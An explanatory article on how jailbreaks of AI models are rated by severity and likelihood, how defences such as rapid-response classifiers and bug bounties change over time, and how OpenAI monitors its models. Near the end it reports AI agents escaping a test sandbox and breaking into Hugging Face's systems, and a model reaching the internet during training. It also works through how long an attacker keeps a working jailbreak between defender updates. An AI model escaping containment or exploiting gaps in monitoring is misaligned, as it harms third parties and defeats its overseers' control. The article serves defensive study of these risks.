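An attack success rate counts a jailbreak that produces a mildly rude poem the same as one that helps with a serious cyberattack, if both break the rules of the test. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework that tries to separate such cases in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four ratings, each from 0 to 3:

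| Rating | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by a highly skilled person | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
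| Ease of discovery | Needs a great deal of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two ratings measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. The framework adds them to get an overall level from low to critical, but the capability gain limits how much the other scores can change the result. The Forum was taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

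In the attacker's payoff, capability gain and scope help determine *V*, the value of a success. Ease of discovery affects how many attempts a first success takes, and ease of deployment affects how much work remains afterwards. Adding the ratings is consistent with the usual practice of multiplying likelihood by severity if each step up represents a multiplication, as it does with logarithms. In its draft of a similar scale, published earlier in 2026, Anthropic described the levels as exponential, with each one several times more serious than the last.

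Both drafts measure capability gain against what attackers can already get elsewhere, so a jailbreak's rating can fall while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In this example, the jailbreak would have had a high capability gain in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it has zero gain today because every scanner detects it.

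Anthropic's draft gives the lowest discovery rating to a method that takes months of specialist work to find or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. If the reporter publishes the method, the rating rises to the maximum. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but two testers who find equally serious weaknesses could report different ratings because one of them kept theirs confidential.

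### Defences that change between rounds

Sharing a red-team report with developers can make its results out of date. Timm and colleagues gave the developers a full version of their report before publication, which let them start blocking the attacks behind the scores. Model updates also change where a model is weak. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal biology jailbreaks that the expert attacks had exposed in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as before in each of the other four areas.

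Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of updating in *Rapid Response*. They assumed that some jailbreaks would always get through, and tested how well a defender could block a whole family of them after seeing only a few examples. A language model generated many variations on each jailbreak the defender had seen. The best of the five methods tested used these variations to train a prompt classifier. After one example of each attack strategy, it cut the share of successful attempts by a factor of more than 240 on attacks similar to the examples and more than 15 on less similar ones.

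Their benchmark ends with the defender's update. In a repeated game, the attacker would move next and would know from the new refusals that something had changed. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days on average to find a universal jailbreak, and the defender needs three days to notice and block it. An attacker who starts again after every update will have a working jailbreak about 3/(30 + 3), or 9 per cent, of the time. If the defender takes 30 days to respond, the figure rises to 50 per cent. Even three days may be enough for the attacker to get everything they wanted, so fast updates work best against harms that require long or repeated use of the model.

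The defender also has to find out about the jailbreak, and an attacker has good reason to keep it secret. Bounties give people a reason to report what they find. With the wider release of Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic warns that the classifiers may change in response to feedback and to what it learns from their use, so a researcher who tests the model in two different months may face different defences.

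OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection whose roles change as a model moves from research to use inside the company and then to public release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. As more people gain access to the model, its training and the controls around the model become more important. OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, inside and outside the company.

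Much of this monitoring treats the model itself as the attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the monitoring that OpenAI has since expanded. Detectors first look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and AI agents can investigate the full record and decide whether a person needs to step in.

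OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through the new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. A replay is a test with a fixed attack, because recorded agents can't react to a monitor that wasn't there when they acted. A September incident gave better evidence because the model was still running. The model had reached the internet through a configuration error during training. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.
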